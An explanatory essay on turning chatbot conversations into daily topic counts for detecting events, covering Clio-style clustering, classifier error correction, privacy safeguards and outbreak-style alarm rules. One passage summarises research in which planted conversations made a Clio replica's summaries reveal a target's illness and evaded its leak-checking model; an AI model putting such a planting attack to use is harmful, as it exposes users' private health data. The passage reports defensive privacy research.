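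A third weakness, present from the start, was that with 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, some terms will fit by accident because they are popular in winter. Google's engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. Outsiders could not test any of these explanations properly because Google never published the 45 terms. News coverage is a plausible reason for the extreme peak in one winter, but it doesn't explain two years of overestimates. The product changes are a more likely cause of those.

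Search data still improved forecasts when combined with the CDC's figures. Lazer and colleagues found that a forecast from the CDC's delayed figures alone had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. ARGO, a model by Shihao Yang and colleagues (2015), combined searches with the CDC's latest reports and recalculated the weight of each search term every week. It was more accurate than Flu Trends. Google stopped publishing its own estimates that year.

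A chatbot company can expect both problems. A frightening news story will bring in people who are only curious, and a new suggested prompt such as "Ask about the storm" will bring in people who wouldn't otherwise have asked. ARGO's solution requires a second source of information that arrives later but is more reliable. For a chatbot, trained reviewers could read a random sample of conversations every week, and the company could then adjust its automatic counts to match their findings.

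A sudden rise in users asking "is this true?" should also be interpreted cautiously, because it can come from accurate but shocking news as easily as from false claims. Of the doubted posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict in early 2026, it judged 51.4% to be true. Another AI model agreed with more than four in five of a sample of those verdicts.

### Working without a date

The war of 2026 began on a Saturday, so an AI company had to rely on whichever staff were on call. It also had to count questions without knowing in advance which words to look for, because nobody was asking about Minab, a city in southern Iran, until a missile hit a girls' school there on the first morning.

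The facts of such an event, or what anyone can confirm about them, also change by the hour. ASL19 describes posts claiming that real footage from the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, while fact-checkers were still tracing it to Minab. Grok repeated one version of that claim and later cited the fact-checkers. Bobek and colleagues found that X users who want a post verified typically ask about six hours after it appears. A community note that volunteers have rated helpful typically takes 21 hours, so for much of the first day people are asking before a reliable correction exists. This delay can be dangerous during storms and fires. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours outpace emergency managers and slow down relief.

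Disasters also tend to be local, and local changes are hard to see in national counts. Imagine a country with 10 million conversations a day, 20,000 of them from a county where a wildfire has started. If a tenth of the county's conversations turn to the fire, they make up 2,000 conversations, or 0.02% of the national total. If one in 1,000 conversations elsewhere is also about the fire, that adds almost 10,000 more, and about five in six conversations about the fire come from outside the county. Counting by county would separate the two groups, where privacy rules allow it, but small counts are harder to monitor. When Pervaiz and colleagues ran alarm rules on the flu data, the least populous region got early warnings about 13 percentage points less often than the most populous ones.

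The wording of a question doesn't reliably separate onlookers from people in danger either. "Which roads out of town are open?" probably comes from someone nearby, but a worried relative abroad might ask it too. Roxana's question about when the war would end could have come from anyone watching the news. Her recorded location might not have helped, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Iran and people there usually reach it through services that make them appear to be in another country. When a storm or a government cuts off the internet, the number of questions from the affected area falls just as the danger increases.

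## Turning private conversations into daily counts

To chart how often users ask about voting each day, a company first has to identify which conversations are about voting. No staff could read millions of private conversations a day, so companies have language models read them.

If the company knows the topic in advance, it can use a classifier, a program that answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as "Is this about elections or voting?" The series is the number of yes answers each day. Because the question stays the same, counts from different days are comparable. However, someone has to think of the question first, and nobody could have done that for Minab.

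Clustering software groups similar conversations without a preset list of topics, and people look through the groups for new ones. A group about Minab could appear on the day of the attack. But the groups change each time the software runs, so their sizes are unreliable as a daily series. A company that wants to detect unexpected events needs clustering to discover new topics and classifiers to count them from then on.

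### How Clio works

The best-documented clustering system is Anthropic's. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. **Facets.** A model reads each conversation and writes a short statement of what the user wanted, such as "explain how to register to vote by post", leaving out names and other private details. This statement is one of several attributes, or facets. Others include the language and the number of turns.
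2. **Embeddings.** Another model converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "Register to vote" and "sign up for the electoral roll" get similar lists although they share few words.
3. **Clusters.** An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centres, k, among the embeddings. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
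4. **Labels.** A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. **Hierarchy.** Clio gathers the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.

The choice of k affects which events are visible. For *Urania*, a study of privacy, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified copy of Clio and set k to give about 150 conversations per cluster on average. At that setting, a sample of 100,000 conversations has roughly 670 clusters. Thirty conversations about a landslide would probably end up in a larger cluster about the weather or road closures.

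To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic transcripts in several languages, on topics they had chosen. Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use because the researchers generated each transcript to fit one category, while real conversations can cover several subjects. The score also covers only broad categories, so it doesn't show that Clio can distinguish questions about registration from questions about polling hours.

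In December 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a company could process a million conversations a day for less than $500.

Anthropic used Clio in the months before the November 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, and Clio clustered them. The company's trust and safety team then reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as one about explaining the US political system. When a cluster looked suspicious, the team often ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations, and removed accounts if the evidence justified it.

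The filter left fewer conversations to cluster, but it also limited what clustering could discover. For example, it might have excluded a conversation in which someone asked for a hundred angry comments about a school closure, meant to hurt a candidate the user never named.

### What companies have built since

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A researcher writes a set of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The software then counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and clusters the answers to open-ended ones.

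Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and then clusters to show what each category contains. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a topic can split into several because Claude described it in different words. If the same number of storm questions form one cluster on Monday and three equal ones on Tuesday, the largest storm cluster shrinks by two-thirds even though interest hasn't changed.

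If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a fault even where there is none, so every question needs to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Cluster titles also tend to overstate harm, partly because Anthropic instructs the model to prefer titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps a team searching for abuse, but the number of alarming titles is a poor measure of how much abuse there is.

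OpenAI relies more on fixed categories. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system removes personal details, applies five classifiers with up to 333 labels each, and publishes only results that combine data from 100 users. Fixed labels suit a daily series because they mean the same thing every day. Microsoft's system for medical conversations is closer to Clio, using models to write summaries and then to cluster and name them.

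Google's main published study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), analyses 15 million interactions with Google's AI products. PPC Land's *Google finds AI touches 68% of jobs* dates these interactions to 6–19 April 2026. A clustering tool called OCTO organises the text, according to Google's *Understanding the AI economy*. Two weeks of data can show ordinary use, but not how use changes with the seasons or after a rare event.

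Anthropic's Economic Index also relied on seven-day samples until it switched to continuous sampling, which made short surges visible. Anthropic found that US tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th, the filing deadline, and dropped sharply on the 16th. In the monthly figures that freesystems used, tax questions were only about 2.4 times as common in April as in May.

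### Choices that change the count

A company that samples the same number of conversations every hour will over-represent the night, when fewer people are online. Anthropic found that requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. and requests for recipes around 6 p.m., so such a sample would overstate the share of sleep requests and understate the share of recipe requests. The company can avoid this by sampling a fixed fraction of traffic, or by weighting each hour's sample by the total number of conversations in that hour.

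Sampling a fixed fraction of conversations yields very little data for less common languages. If a language accounts for 0.5% of conversations, a sample of 250,000 contains about 1,250 in that language, and about six of those are on a topic with a 0.51% share. To track topics in that language over time, the company has to sample extra conversations from it and give them less weight in the overall figures.

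**Unit.** A frightened person who sends 200 messages in one night adds 200 to a message count but only one to a count of conversations or accounts. Message counts also depend heavily on the product. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, but one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool.

Conversations are a reasonable default unit to count, with accounts as a check on how many people are involved. But a conversation can start before an event and turn to it later. If someone begins planning dinner at six and asks about an earthquake at seven, a system that gives each conversation one topic may label it only as recipes. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, yet Insights assigns each conversation to only one cluster. A classifier for monitoring should allow several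 labels and record the time of the message that raised each topic.

The choice of denominator can make a topic appear to grow when interest in it hasn't changed. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Suppose that 1% of personal conversations are about loneliness every day of the week. As a share of all conversations, loneliness would rise from 0.35% to almost 0.5% each Saturday, an increase of about 40%, because people were using the products less for work. Dividing by personal conversations instead would remove this effect.

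A surge in one topic also lowers the shares of other topics. If elections grow from 0.5% to 5% of conversations and nothing else changes, every other topic's share falls by about 4.5%. A company that keeps the raw counts can see that interest in those topics hasn't fallen.

**Time zone.** Many computer systems record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but local time works better for daily counts. On 3 November 2026, the UTC day ended at 7 p.m. in New York and 4 p.m. in Los Angeles, while polls in most states were still open. A chart of UTC days would count most questions about how to vote under 3 November and most questions about who won under 4 November, and it would split the evening's surge between the two days. Hourly counts in UTC are useful when one event affects several countries at once.

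Automated accounts can inflate daily counts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes how the company used Clio in September 2024 to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules. A similar network sending 5,000 conversations a day about one ballot measure could double a daily count of voting conversations that is normally 5,000. The number of conversations per account would reveal a small network, but a network with thousands of accounts could look like the public.

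Legitimate software can cause the same problem. A news service that sends every headline to a model for a summary will generate thousands of requests about an earthquake even if no person asks about it. The company should count automated traffic in a separate series, because excluding it entirely would hide abuse.

Someone could also plant conversations to make a topic look larger. Anthropic considers this impractical in its research studies, partly because it reveals the dates of a sample only after the study. Monitoring lacks that protection because it samples every day, so a person who wanted to waste reviewers' time with false alerts wouldn't have to guess when to act.

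### How a classifier's mistakes shrink a surge

A classifier misses some conversations on its topic and includes some that don't belong. Its sensitivity is the share of conversations on the topic that it includes, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it leaves out. This sensitivity is different from an alarm rule's sensitivity to real shifts.

Suppose an election classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the true shares are the ones Anthropic published for September and Election Day. Out of every million conversations, it would produce these counts:

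| | September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about elections | 5,100 | 50,000 |
| Election conversations it labels correctly | 4,590 | 45,000 |
| Other conversations it labels by mistake | 9,949 | 9,500 |
| All conversations it labels "elections" | 14,539 | 54,500 |
| Measured share | 1.45% | 5.45% |

The true share rises almost tenfold, but the measured share rises less than fourfold. False matches cause nearly all of this distortion, even though they come from only one percent of other conversations. In September, nearly all conversations are about something else, so false matches make up two-thirds of the count, compared with about a sixth on Election Day.

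The measured share follows from the two error rates:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Election Day, the equation gives (0.0545 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0445 / 0.89, or 5%. For September, it gives 0.51%. The equation also shows that errors affect ratios much more than differences. The measured rise is 4.0 percentage points, while the true rise is 4.5.

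The correction works only if the company knows its error rates precisely. Suppose the specificity is 99.5% but the company believes it is 99%. The measured share in September would be about 0.96%, and the formula would give an estimated true share of −0.05%, which is impossible. To know the specificity well enough to estimate the September share to within about 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check roughly 150,000 conversations that were not about elections.

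Reviewers can reach the same precision with less work by checking a random 1,000 of the conversations that the classifier labelled "elections". In September they would find that about 32% were about elections. Multiplying the measured 1.45% by 32% and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives 0.51%, again to within about 0.05 points, provided the company knows the sensitivity well. However, the 32% applies only to September. On Election Day it would be 83%, so reviewers have to draw a new sample whenever the query mix changes.

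If Anthropic's published September figure of 0.51% is an uncorrected count, at most about 0.51% of conversations on other topics can have been false matches, because a higher rate would have produced a higher figure. Any false matches would mean that the true September share was lower and that the rise on Election Day was probably more than tenfold.

A specificity of 99% is too low for detecting rare misuse. Out of a million conversations in September, the example classifier would find 18 of the 20 election violations, along with about 10,000 false matches. If violations rose tenfold, the number of conversations it flags would increase by only 1.6%. For such topics, a company needs a much more specific classifier or a more careful check of every conversation the first one flags.

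An event also brings new names and slang, which can change the classifier's error rates. If these cut the election classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 60% on Election Day, the measured share would be 3.95%, and the usual correction would give 3.3% instead of the true 5%. Error rates from a quiet month are therefore least reliable on the days that matter most, so reviewers should check a fresh sample during the event, including some conversations that the classifier did not label.

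Clustering can help find such mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers, cluster by cluster. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often missed sexually explicit text in translation requests. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The comparison treated Claude's scores as correct, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that Claude shared with the classifiers.

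### Privacy limits and what they hide

All these checks require someone to read real conversations, which the research version of Clio is designed to prevent. It has four layers of privacy protection. A model leaves out private details when it summarizes each conversation and again when it summarizes each cluster. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no cluster with private data.

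Mistakes are hard to notice when researchers can't read the conversations being classified. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers, the groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data, because people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes. A company could instead check its classifier on conversations from users who have agreed to human review, though those users may not be typical.

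Minimum cluster sizes protect people in small groups, but they can hide a small crisis. In the imaginary wildfire, a county's residents had 2,000 conversations about the fire on a day when the whole country had 10 million conversations on all topics. A random sample of 250,000 would include about 50 of the residents' conversations. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 as an example of a minimum size, so a cluster of these conversations would barely meet it. A fire with 400 such conversations would contribute about ten to the sample, and the software would drop them or merge them with others. Questions from onlookers elsewhere would still reveal the fire, but questions about which roads were open would be the most likely to disappear. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, which would hide more of these questions.

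In 2024, Clio did not support analysis by geography. Anthropic presented this as a way to limit the data it collected, but the restriction also made it impossible to separate residents of an affected area from people following events from elsewhere. The Economic Index now publishes figures for individual US states, so the company has since relaxed the restriction in at least some of its research.

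Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate version of Clio for safety teams, whose results staff can link to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check so that the company can act against people who break its rules. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results. When Tamkin and colleagues wrote, Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

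There is a good case for this arrangement. The spam network couldn't be detected from any single conversation, and finding it without clustering would have required people to read far more private text. The company also needs more than an anonymous total to stop an account. And Anthropic disclosed the system when it could have kept it secret.

The objection is that a tool that can find spammers can also find people who ask about abortion, a protest or a banned religion. Users have to rely on the company's access controls, which the company could loosen or a government could try to override. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the risk to civil liberties, and the civil society experts they consulted raised the question of government access.

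Even the research version may leak private information. Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy of Clio, filled it with public chats and synthetic medical conversations, and showed that an outsider could plant conversations that made the published summaries reveal a target's illness. The attack succeeded for up to 65% of targets, but for about 2% when the system ran on Claude models and processed 100,000 chats. The model meant to catch leaks missed all 163 summaries in which the attack exposed a disease.

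Anthropic had commissioned its own test from a group at Imperial College London, which in two weeks could not identify any user from the data Anthropic planned to release. The company thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that doing so would be far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit should assume a stronger attacker, particularly now that outside researchers help design studies.

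Random sampling supports Anthropic's side of this argument. An attacker can plant thousands of conversations to make sure that some enter the sample, but can't make sure that the victim's conversation does. If the company samples one conversation in 100, an attack on a single conversation fails at least 99 times in 100. This protection weakens as the sample grows, and a company that watches for rare dangers needs a very large sample. The safest course is to publish plain counts for fixed topics and keep model-written summaries inside the company, since a count is far less likely to reveal a user's diagnosis.

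### What a mathematical guarantee costs

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on models following instructions, as Clio's protections do. It adds random noise to results so that including or removing any one conversation hardly changes what an observer could see. Formally, for any possible result, the probability with the conversation included is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a tiny allowance δ, and the same holds in reverse. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The probability can change by a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1, but by about 22,000 when ε is 10, at which point the guarantee is very weak.

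Liu and colleagues applied this to clustering in a system called Urania. It adds noise to the cluster centres, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, and a model then writes each summary from the keywords alone. Using a public set of chatbot conversations, they measured how many of the topics in non-private summaries Urania recovered. It recovered 91% with no noise, 72% with ε at 10 for the clustering step, and 46% with ε at 8. With ε at 2, which is still a fairly weak privacy guarantee, it recovered 8%, and the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300.

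This loss is a severe problem for discovering unexpected events. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, but small, unusual ones are the most likely to have done so, and most crises start out that way. When a model compared the remaining private summaries with ordinary ones, it chose the private version 62% to 70% of the time, though it gave both kinds low scores when it rated them separately.

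Counting a known topic is much easier. With ε at 1, the simplest method adds noise of about 1.4 conversations to a daily count, which is negligible for a voting series of 5,000. But this protects only a single conversation, and people have many. Protecting everything one person does in a day, assuming a limit of 20 conversations, raises the noise to about 28. That leaves the voting series usable, but not a count of ten harmful conversations. Protecting everything the person does in a year at the same ε raises the noise to about 10,300 a day, twice the voting count. Better methods can reduce these figures, but Liu and colleagues list both protecting whole users and handling continuously arriving data as unsolved problems for systems like theirs.

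Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system suited to counting conversations on fixed topics. A model runs inside secure hardware and answers set questions about each conversation, such as what its topic is. Only noisy totals leave the hardware, and outsiders can inspect the software to confirm this. A company could build a daily series this way without its staff seeing any labelled conversations. After an alert, though, reviewers could not open the conversations behind it, so the company would need a separate, less private system for investigations.

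## Alarm rules that need only a few days of history

When users first asked about Minab, no company had a record of how often people normally asked about it. Health departments had a similar problem in the autumn of 2001. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) reports that most alarm rules then required at least five years of data. After the anthrax letters, officials wanted rules that could start within about a week, and the ones the CDC produced are still widely used. They would also suit a chatbot company that has just begun counting questions about a topic.

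### Mean plus three standard deviations

The simplest rule, called a Shewhart rule, produces an alert when today's count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. The standard deviation measures how far daily counts typically fall from their mean. The engineer Walter Shewhart developed such rules for factories in the 1920s. The rule tests each day separately, regardless of the previous day's count.

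Suppose Anthropic had spread its September sample of 250,000 conversations evenly over the week, which is about 35,700 a day. At 0.51%, about 182 of them would be about elections or voting. If conversations arrive independently of each other, this count follows the Poisson model, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean. The standard deviation is then the square root of 182, or 13.5, and the alarm line is:

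182 + 3 × 13.5 ≈ 223

Under the Poisson model, the daily count would cross this threshold by chance about once every 18 months. If 5% of the sample were about elections, as in Anthropic's Election Day data, the count would be about 1,790, or 119 standard deviations above the baseline. Any sensible rule would catch a jump that large, but the choice of rule matters for smaller or slower shifts.

### Why the real line must sit higher

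Conversations don't arrive independently. Thousands of people ask about the same candidate on the evening of a televised debate, while hardly anyone does on a quiet Sunday. Daily counts therefore vary more than the Poisson model allows. Statisticians call this overdispersion and often measure it by dividing the variance by the mean. The ratio is 1 for a Poisson series and higher for an overdispersed one.

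Noufaily and colleagues used variance-to-mean ratios from 1 to 4 when they simulated 16 series to resemble those that English health officials monitor. A ratio of 4 doubles the standard deviation of the election series to 27 and raises the alarm line to 263. A company that left the line at 223 would get a false alert on about 7% of ordinary days, or two a month from this one topic.

The Poisson line becomes more misleading as the sample grows, because a larger sample reduces sampling error in the measured share but not the real changes in that share from day to day. Suppose the news makes the true share of election conversations vary by about 10% from day to day. In the sample of 35,700, this variation and sampling error together give a standard deviation of about 23, so the line should be at 250, or 37% above the baseline. With ten times as many conversations, the line should still be 31%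 above the baseline. The Poisson formula would put it only 7% above, and about one ordinary day in four would cross it.

The ratio of variance to mean has to come from past counts, which include past events. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, studied daily reports of this mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. The mean was 1.53 cases a day and the variance 13.76, a ratio of 9. Without the outbreak periods, the mean was 0.26 and the variance 0.31, a ratio of 1.2, so most of the extra variation came from the outbreaks. If a company estimates ordinary variation from a year that includes an election, it will set the alarm line too high to detect most other events.

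### C1, C2 and C3

The CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) calculates both the mean and the standard deviation from seven recent days. It has three main rules:

- **C1** = (today's count − mean of days t−7 to t−1) / standard deviation of the same days
- **C2** = (today's count − mean of days t−9 to t−3) / standard deviation of the same days
- **C3** = the sum, over today and the two days before, of C2 − 1, counting any negative value as zero

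Day t is today. C1 and C2 produce an alert above 3, and C3 above 2. C2 leaves the two most recent days out of its baseline so that the start of a surge doesn't raise it. C3 adds up moderately high scores, so if C2 is 1.8 on three days in a row, C3 reaches 2.4 and produces an alert even though C2 never reaches 3.

C2 can start after nine days, which makes it useful for new systems. In *Evaluation of Outbreak Detection Performance Using Multi-Stream Syndromic Surveillance for Influenza-Like Illness*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2014) chose EARS for six towns in rural China because the surveillance system there was new. They used the first nine days of April 2012 as background and added their first simulated outbreak on the tenth. The rules also work on counts of text. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* applied C2 and C3 to the daily number of news reports about each disease in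 each country, with thresholds tuned on five training series.

The "C" in C1, C2 and C3 stands for cumulative sum, a method that carries evidence forward from day to day. The name is misleading, because C1 and C2 carry nothing forward, and Noufaily and colleagues class most of the EARS rules as Shewhart rules. But *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks* gives a formula for the same three rules that adds the previous day's score to the current one. Software that offers "C1" may use either version, so it is worth checking which one it contains.

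Seven days are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If the week was unusually calm, the alarm threshold will be too low. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, point out that EARS treats the C1 score as if it followed a standard normal distribution, instead of computing a proper prediction interval that would allow for this uncertainty. A standard normal score exceeds 3 on about 0.13% of days, or once every two years. Because C1 estimates both the mean and the standard deviation from seven days, it exceeds 3 on about 1.5% of days, which means a false alert every nine weeks even if the data are normally distributed and nothing has changed.

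The rules raise more false alarms on realistic data. Hutwagner and colleagues at the CDC simulated series with weekday patterns, holidays and seasons. In the series without outbreaks, C1 and C2 fired on 2.8% of days and C3 on 4.8%. When the researchers added outbreaks, C1 caught 60% of them, C2 71% and C3 82%. C3 caught more partly because it fires more often, so these figures don't show that it is a better rule. One-day spikes were the hardest to catch, presumably because a rule has only one chance to fire.

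### How a slow climb hides itself

Suppose questions about an election grow by exactly 10% a day and today's count is 100. The counts for the previous seven days were then 90.9, 82.6, 75.1, 68.3, 62.1, 56.4 and 51.3, with a mean of 69.5 and a standard deviation of 14.3.

C1 = (100 − 69.5) / 14.3 ≈ 2.1

The score stays the same each day because the mean and the standard deviation also grow by 10% a day, so C1 never reaches 3. At this rate, the election series would rise from 0.51% to 5% of conversations in 24 days without an alert, although the same rise in one day would be obvious.

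C2 compares today with days t−9 to t−3, which have a mean of 57.5 and a standard deviation of 11.8.

C2 = (100 − 57.5) / 11.8 ≈ 3.6

The two-day gap is enough to make the rule fire, but not when growth is too slow. By the same calculation, C2 stays below 3 when a series grows by less than about 3% a day, even though that rate would double it in a little over three weeks. C1 reaches 3 only once growth is nearly 40% a day.

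Noise in real counts would push C1 over the line on some days and keep C2 under it on others, but the overall pattern is the same. If the climb begins after a flat week at 182 and the counts have Poisson noise, C1's typical score peaks at about 2.6 on the third day and then falls, while C2 typically fires that same day. With a variance-to-mean ratio of 4, C2 doesn't fire until about the fifth day.

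The moving baseline causes all of this. An alarm line fixed at 263 would catch the 10% climb on its fourth day, when the count reaches 266. But a fixed line goes out of date as the product gains users or a campaign season begins, so a company has to revise it. When a series has a longer history, the usual solution is to fit a regression model to that history, which the next section covers.

A moving baseline also makes a second event harder to detect soon after the first. Salmon and colleagues applied C1 to German salmonella reports from 2011, when contaminated sprouts caused an outbreak. The alarm line was so high just afterwards that a smaller outbreak would have gone unnoticed. The same would happen in the election series. On the day after the vote, C1's baseline would contain six days at 182 and one at 1,790, which puts the alarm line at about 2,230. For a week, a false rumour about vote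 counting could multiply questions tenfold without an alert. C2 would keep its low line for two more days and then have the same problem for a week. A company can prevent this by leaving days with a confirmed event out of the baseline.

### Four repairs to the seven-day baseline

Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, tested fixes to C2 on daily counts from 308 US military facilities, mostly outpatient clinics, and 340 hospital emergency departments. They added extra cases to each day's real count and checked whether the rule detected them. They set each version's threshold so that it fired on 1% of days, which makes the versions directly comparable. To fire at that rate, the original C2 needed a threshold higher than the usual 3, such as 3.9 in military facilities with four to six visits a day.

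The table shows the share of added cases that the rule caught as the researchers made each change in turn.

| Version of C2 | Military clinics | Emergency departments |
|---|---|---|
| Original (7-day baseline) | 40.6% | 40.2% |
| + adjusts for total visits | 43.9% | 39.1% |
| + standard deviation of at least 1 | 70.8% | 53.6% |
| + 28-day baseline | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| + separate weekday and weekend baselines | 82.0% | 62.1% |

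The first change is to scale the expected count to the size of the day's sample. If 0.51% of recent conversations were about elections and today's sample has only 25,000 conversations, the expected number about elections should be 128 instead of 182. This matters little when the daily sample is always the same size, but a company needs it if it samples a fixed fraction of its traffic, because the sample size then varies with traffic.

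Setting a minimum standard deviation produced the largest gain in the clinics. Without a realistic minimum, a topic that had no conversations for a week would trigger an alert as soon as one person mentioned it. The election series, with a standard deviation of 27, would never need this minimum, but it would be necessary for a small language or a newly discovered topic.

Separate weekend baselines helped the clinics, which saw only 3% to 4% of their weekly visits on each weekend day. They slightly hurt the emergency departments, which were about equally busy all week, because the rule then had to use older data to find comparable days. Hutwagner and colleagues had argued that a seven-day baseline already allows for weekday differences, since it contains one of each day. Those differences do raise the alarm threshold, but the rule still compares a busy Monday with an average that includes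 Sunday. A chatbot company probably has topics of both kinds, such as spreadsheet questions that drop on weekends and insomnia questions that stay about level all week, so it should check each topic's weekly pattern before splitting its baseline.

New York City's health department made a similar check. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports that using longer baselines and treating weekends separately hardly improved the department's predictions of daily counts. The city adopted only the minimum standard deviation and the adjustment for total visits. However, predictive accuracy may be the wrong test for the longer baseline. Tokars and colleagues also found that it made the expected counts no more accurate, but it helped by making the standard deviation, and therefore the alarm threshold, steadier.

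### Adding up evidence over several days

Suppose a false story about voting machines raises the election series from 182 to 230 a day and keeps it there. With a standard deviation of 27, a single day at 230 is unremarkable, but a full week at that level is remarkable. Two common rules can combine the evidence from several days.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes each new count with the previous average. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform*, a software manual, gives the formula:

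EWMA today = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × EWMA yesterday

The average starts at the baseline. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ gives earlier days more weight. With λ at 0.2, today's count has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. Averaging also reduces noise. Once the rule has run for a while, the EWMA's standard deviation is the daily counts' standard deviation multiplied by √(λ / (2 − λ)), which is one third when λ is 0.2. Three standard deviations above the baseline is then 182 + 3 × 9 = 209.

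The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up how far each count exceeds the baseline plus an allowance, K:

S today = the larger of 0 and (S yesterday + today's count − baseline − K)

It produces an alert when S exceeds a limit, H. A common choice for K is half the rise that the company wants to catch, so for a rise of 48 a day K is 24. An ordinary day at 182 then lowers S by 24, and a day at 230 raises it by 24. S can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't delay the next alert. The table below sets H at 80 and leaves out random noise. All three rules use a baseline fixed at 182.

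| Rule | A one-day spike must exceed | Alert if counts stay at 230 | Alert if counts grow 3% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day rule, line at 263 | 263 | None | Day 13 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 317 | Day 4 | Day 8 |
| CUSUM, K = 24, H = 80 | 286 | Day 4 | Day 9 |

The EWMA and the CUSUM catch small lasting shifts sooner than the one-day rule, but they need a bigger spike to react to a single day. Raising λ towards 1 makes the EWMA behave more like the one-day rule. A larger K makes the CUSUM ignore small drifts, including real ones. Doubling H to 160 would reduce false alerts, but the CUSUM would then need seven days at 230 to raise an alert instead of four.

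Engineers usually compare such settings by the average run length, the mean number of days until an alert, which should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, another software manual, describes how to look up combinations of weight and limit that give a desired run length. The published values typically assume independent, normally distributed counts, so a company should check its setting on its own past data.

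Memory is a disadvantage once an event has passed. After an Election Day at 1,790, the CUSUM above would stand at 1,584 and fall by 24 a day, so it would keep alerting for two months of ordinary days. The EWMA would take 12 days to settle. Reviewers should reset the rule to its starting value once they have confirmed an event.

Both rules also need a baseline. In New South Wales, officials preparing for the 2003 Rugby World Cup had only a month of emergency department data. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* describes how they built a CUSUM that used the count from the same weekday a week earlier as each day's expected count. This accounts for weekday patterns, but each expected count comes from a single noisy day, which doubles the variance of each difference. If a surge lasts more than a week, its earlier days also become the baseline for its later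 ones.

### EARS against CUSUM on real outbreaks

Watkins and colleagues compared the two families of rules on almost 14 years of daily Ross River virus reports, from 1991 to 2004. Two epidemiologists marked 15 outbreaks on a chart of the data. The researchers then set each rule's threshold so that all had about the same false-alert rate, first one in 200 ordinary days and then one in 1,000.

Their CUSUM used the negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for overdispersion. From a baseline with mean u and variance σ², it calculates r = u² / (σ² − u) and c₀ = u / (σ² − u), so that the mean is r / c₀. To catch a rise of two standard deviations, c₁ is the value that makes r / c₁ equal to u + 2σ. Each day the CUSUM adds the new count and subtracts:

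k = r × ln[c₀(1 + c₁) / (c₁(1 + c₀))] / ln[(1 + c₀) / (1 + c₁)]

For the election series, which has a mean of 182 and a variance of 728, k is about 207. This is close to the midpoint between the ordinary level of 182 and the raised level of 236, so the formula gives nearly the same allowance as the rule of thumb for K.

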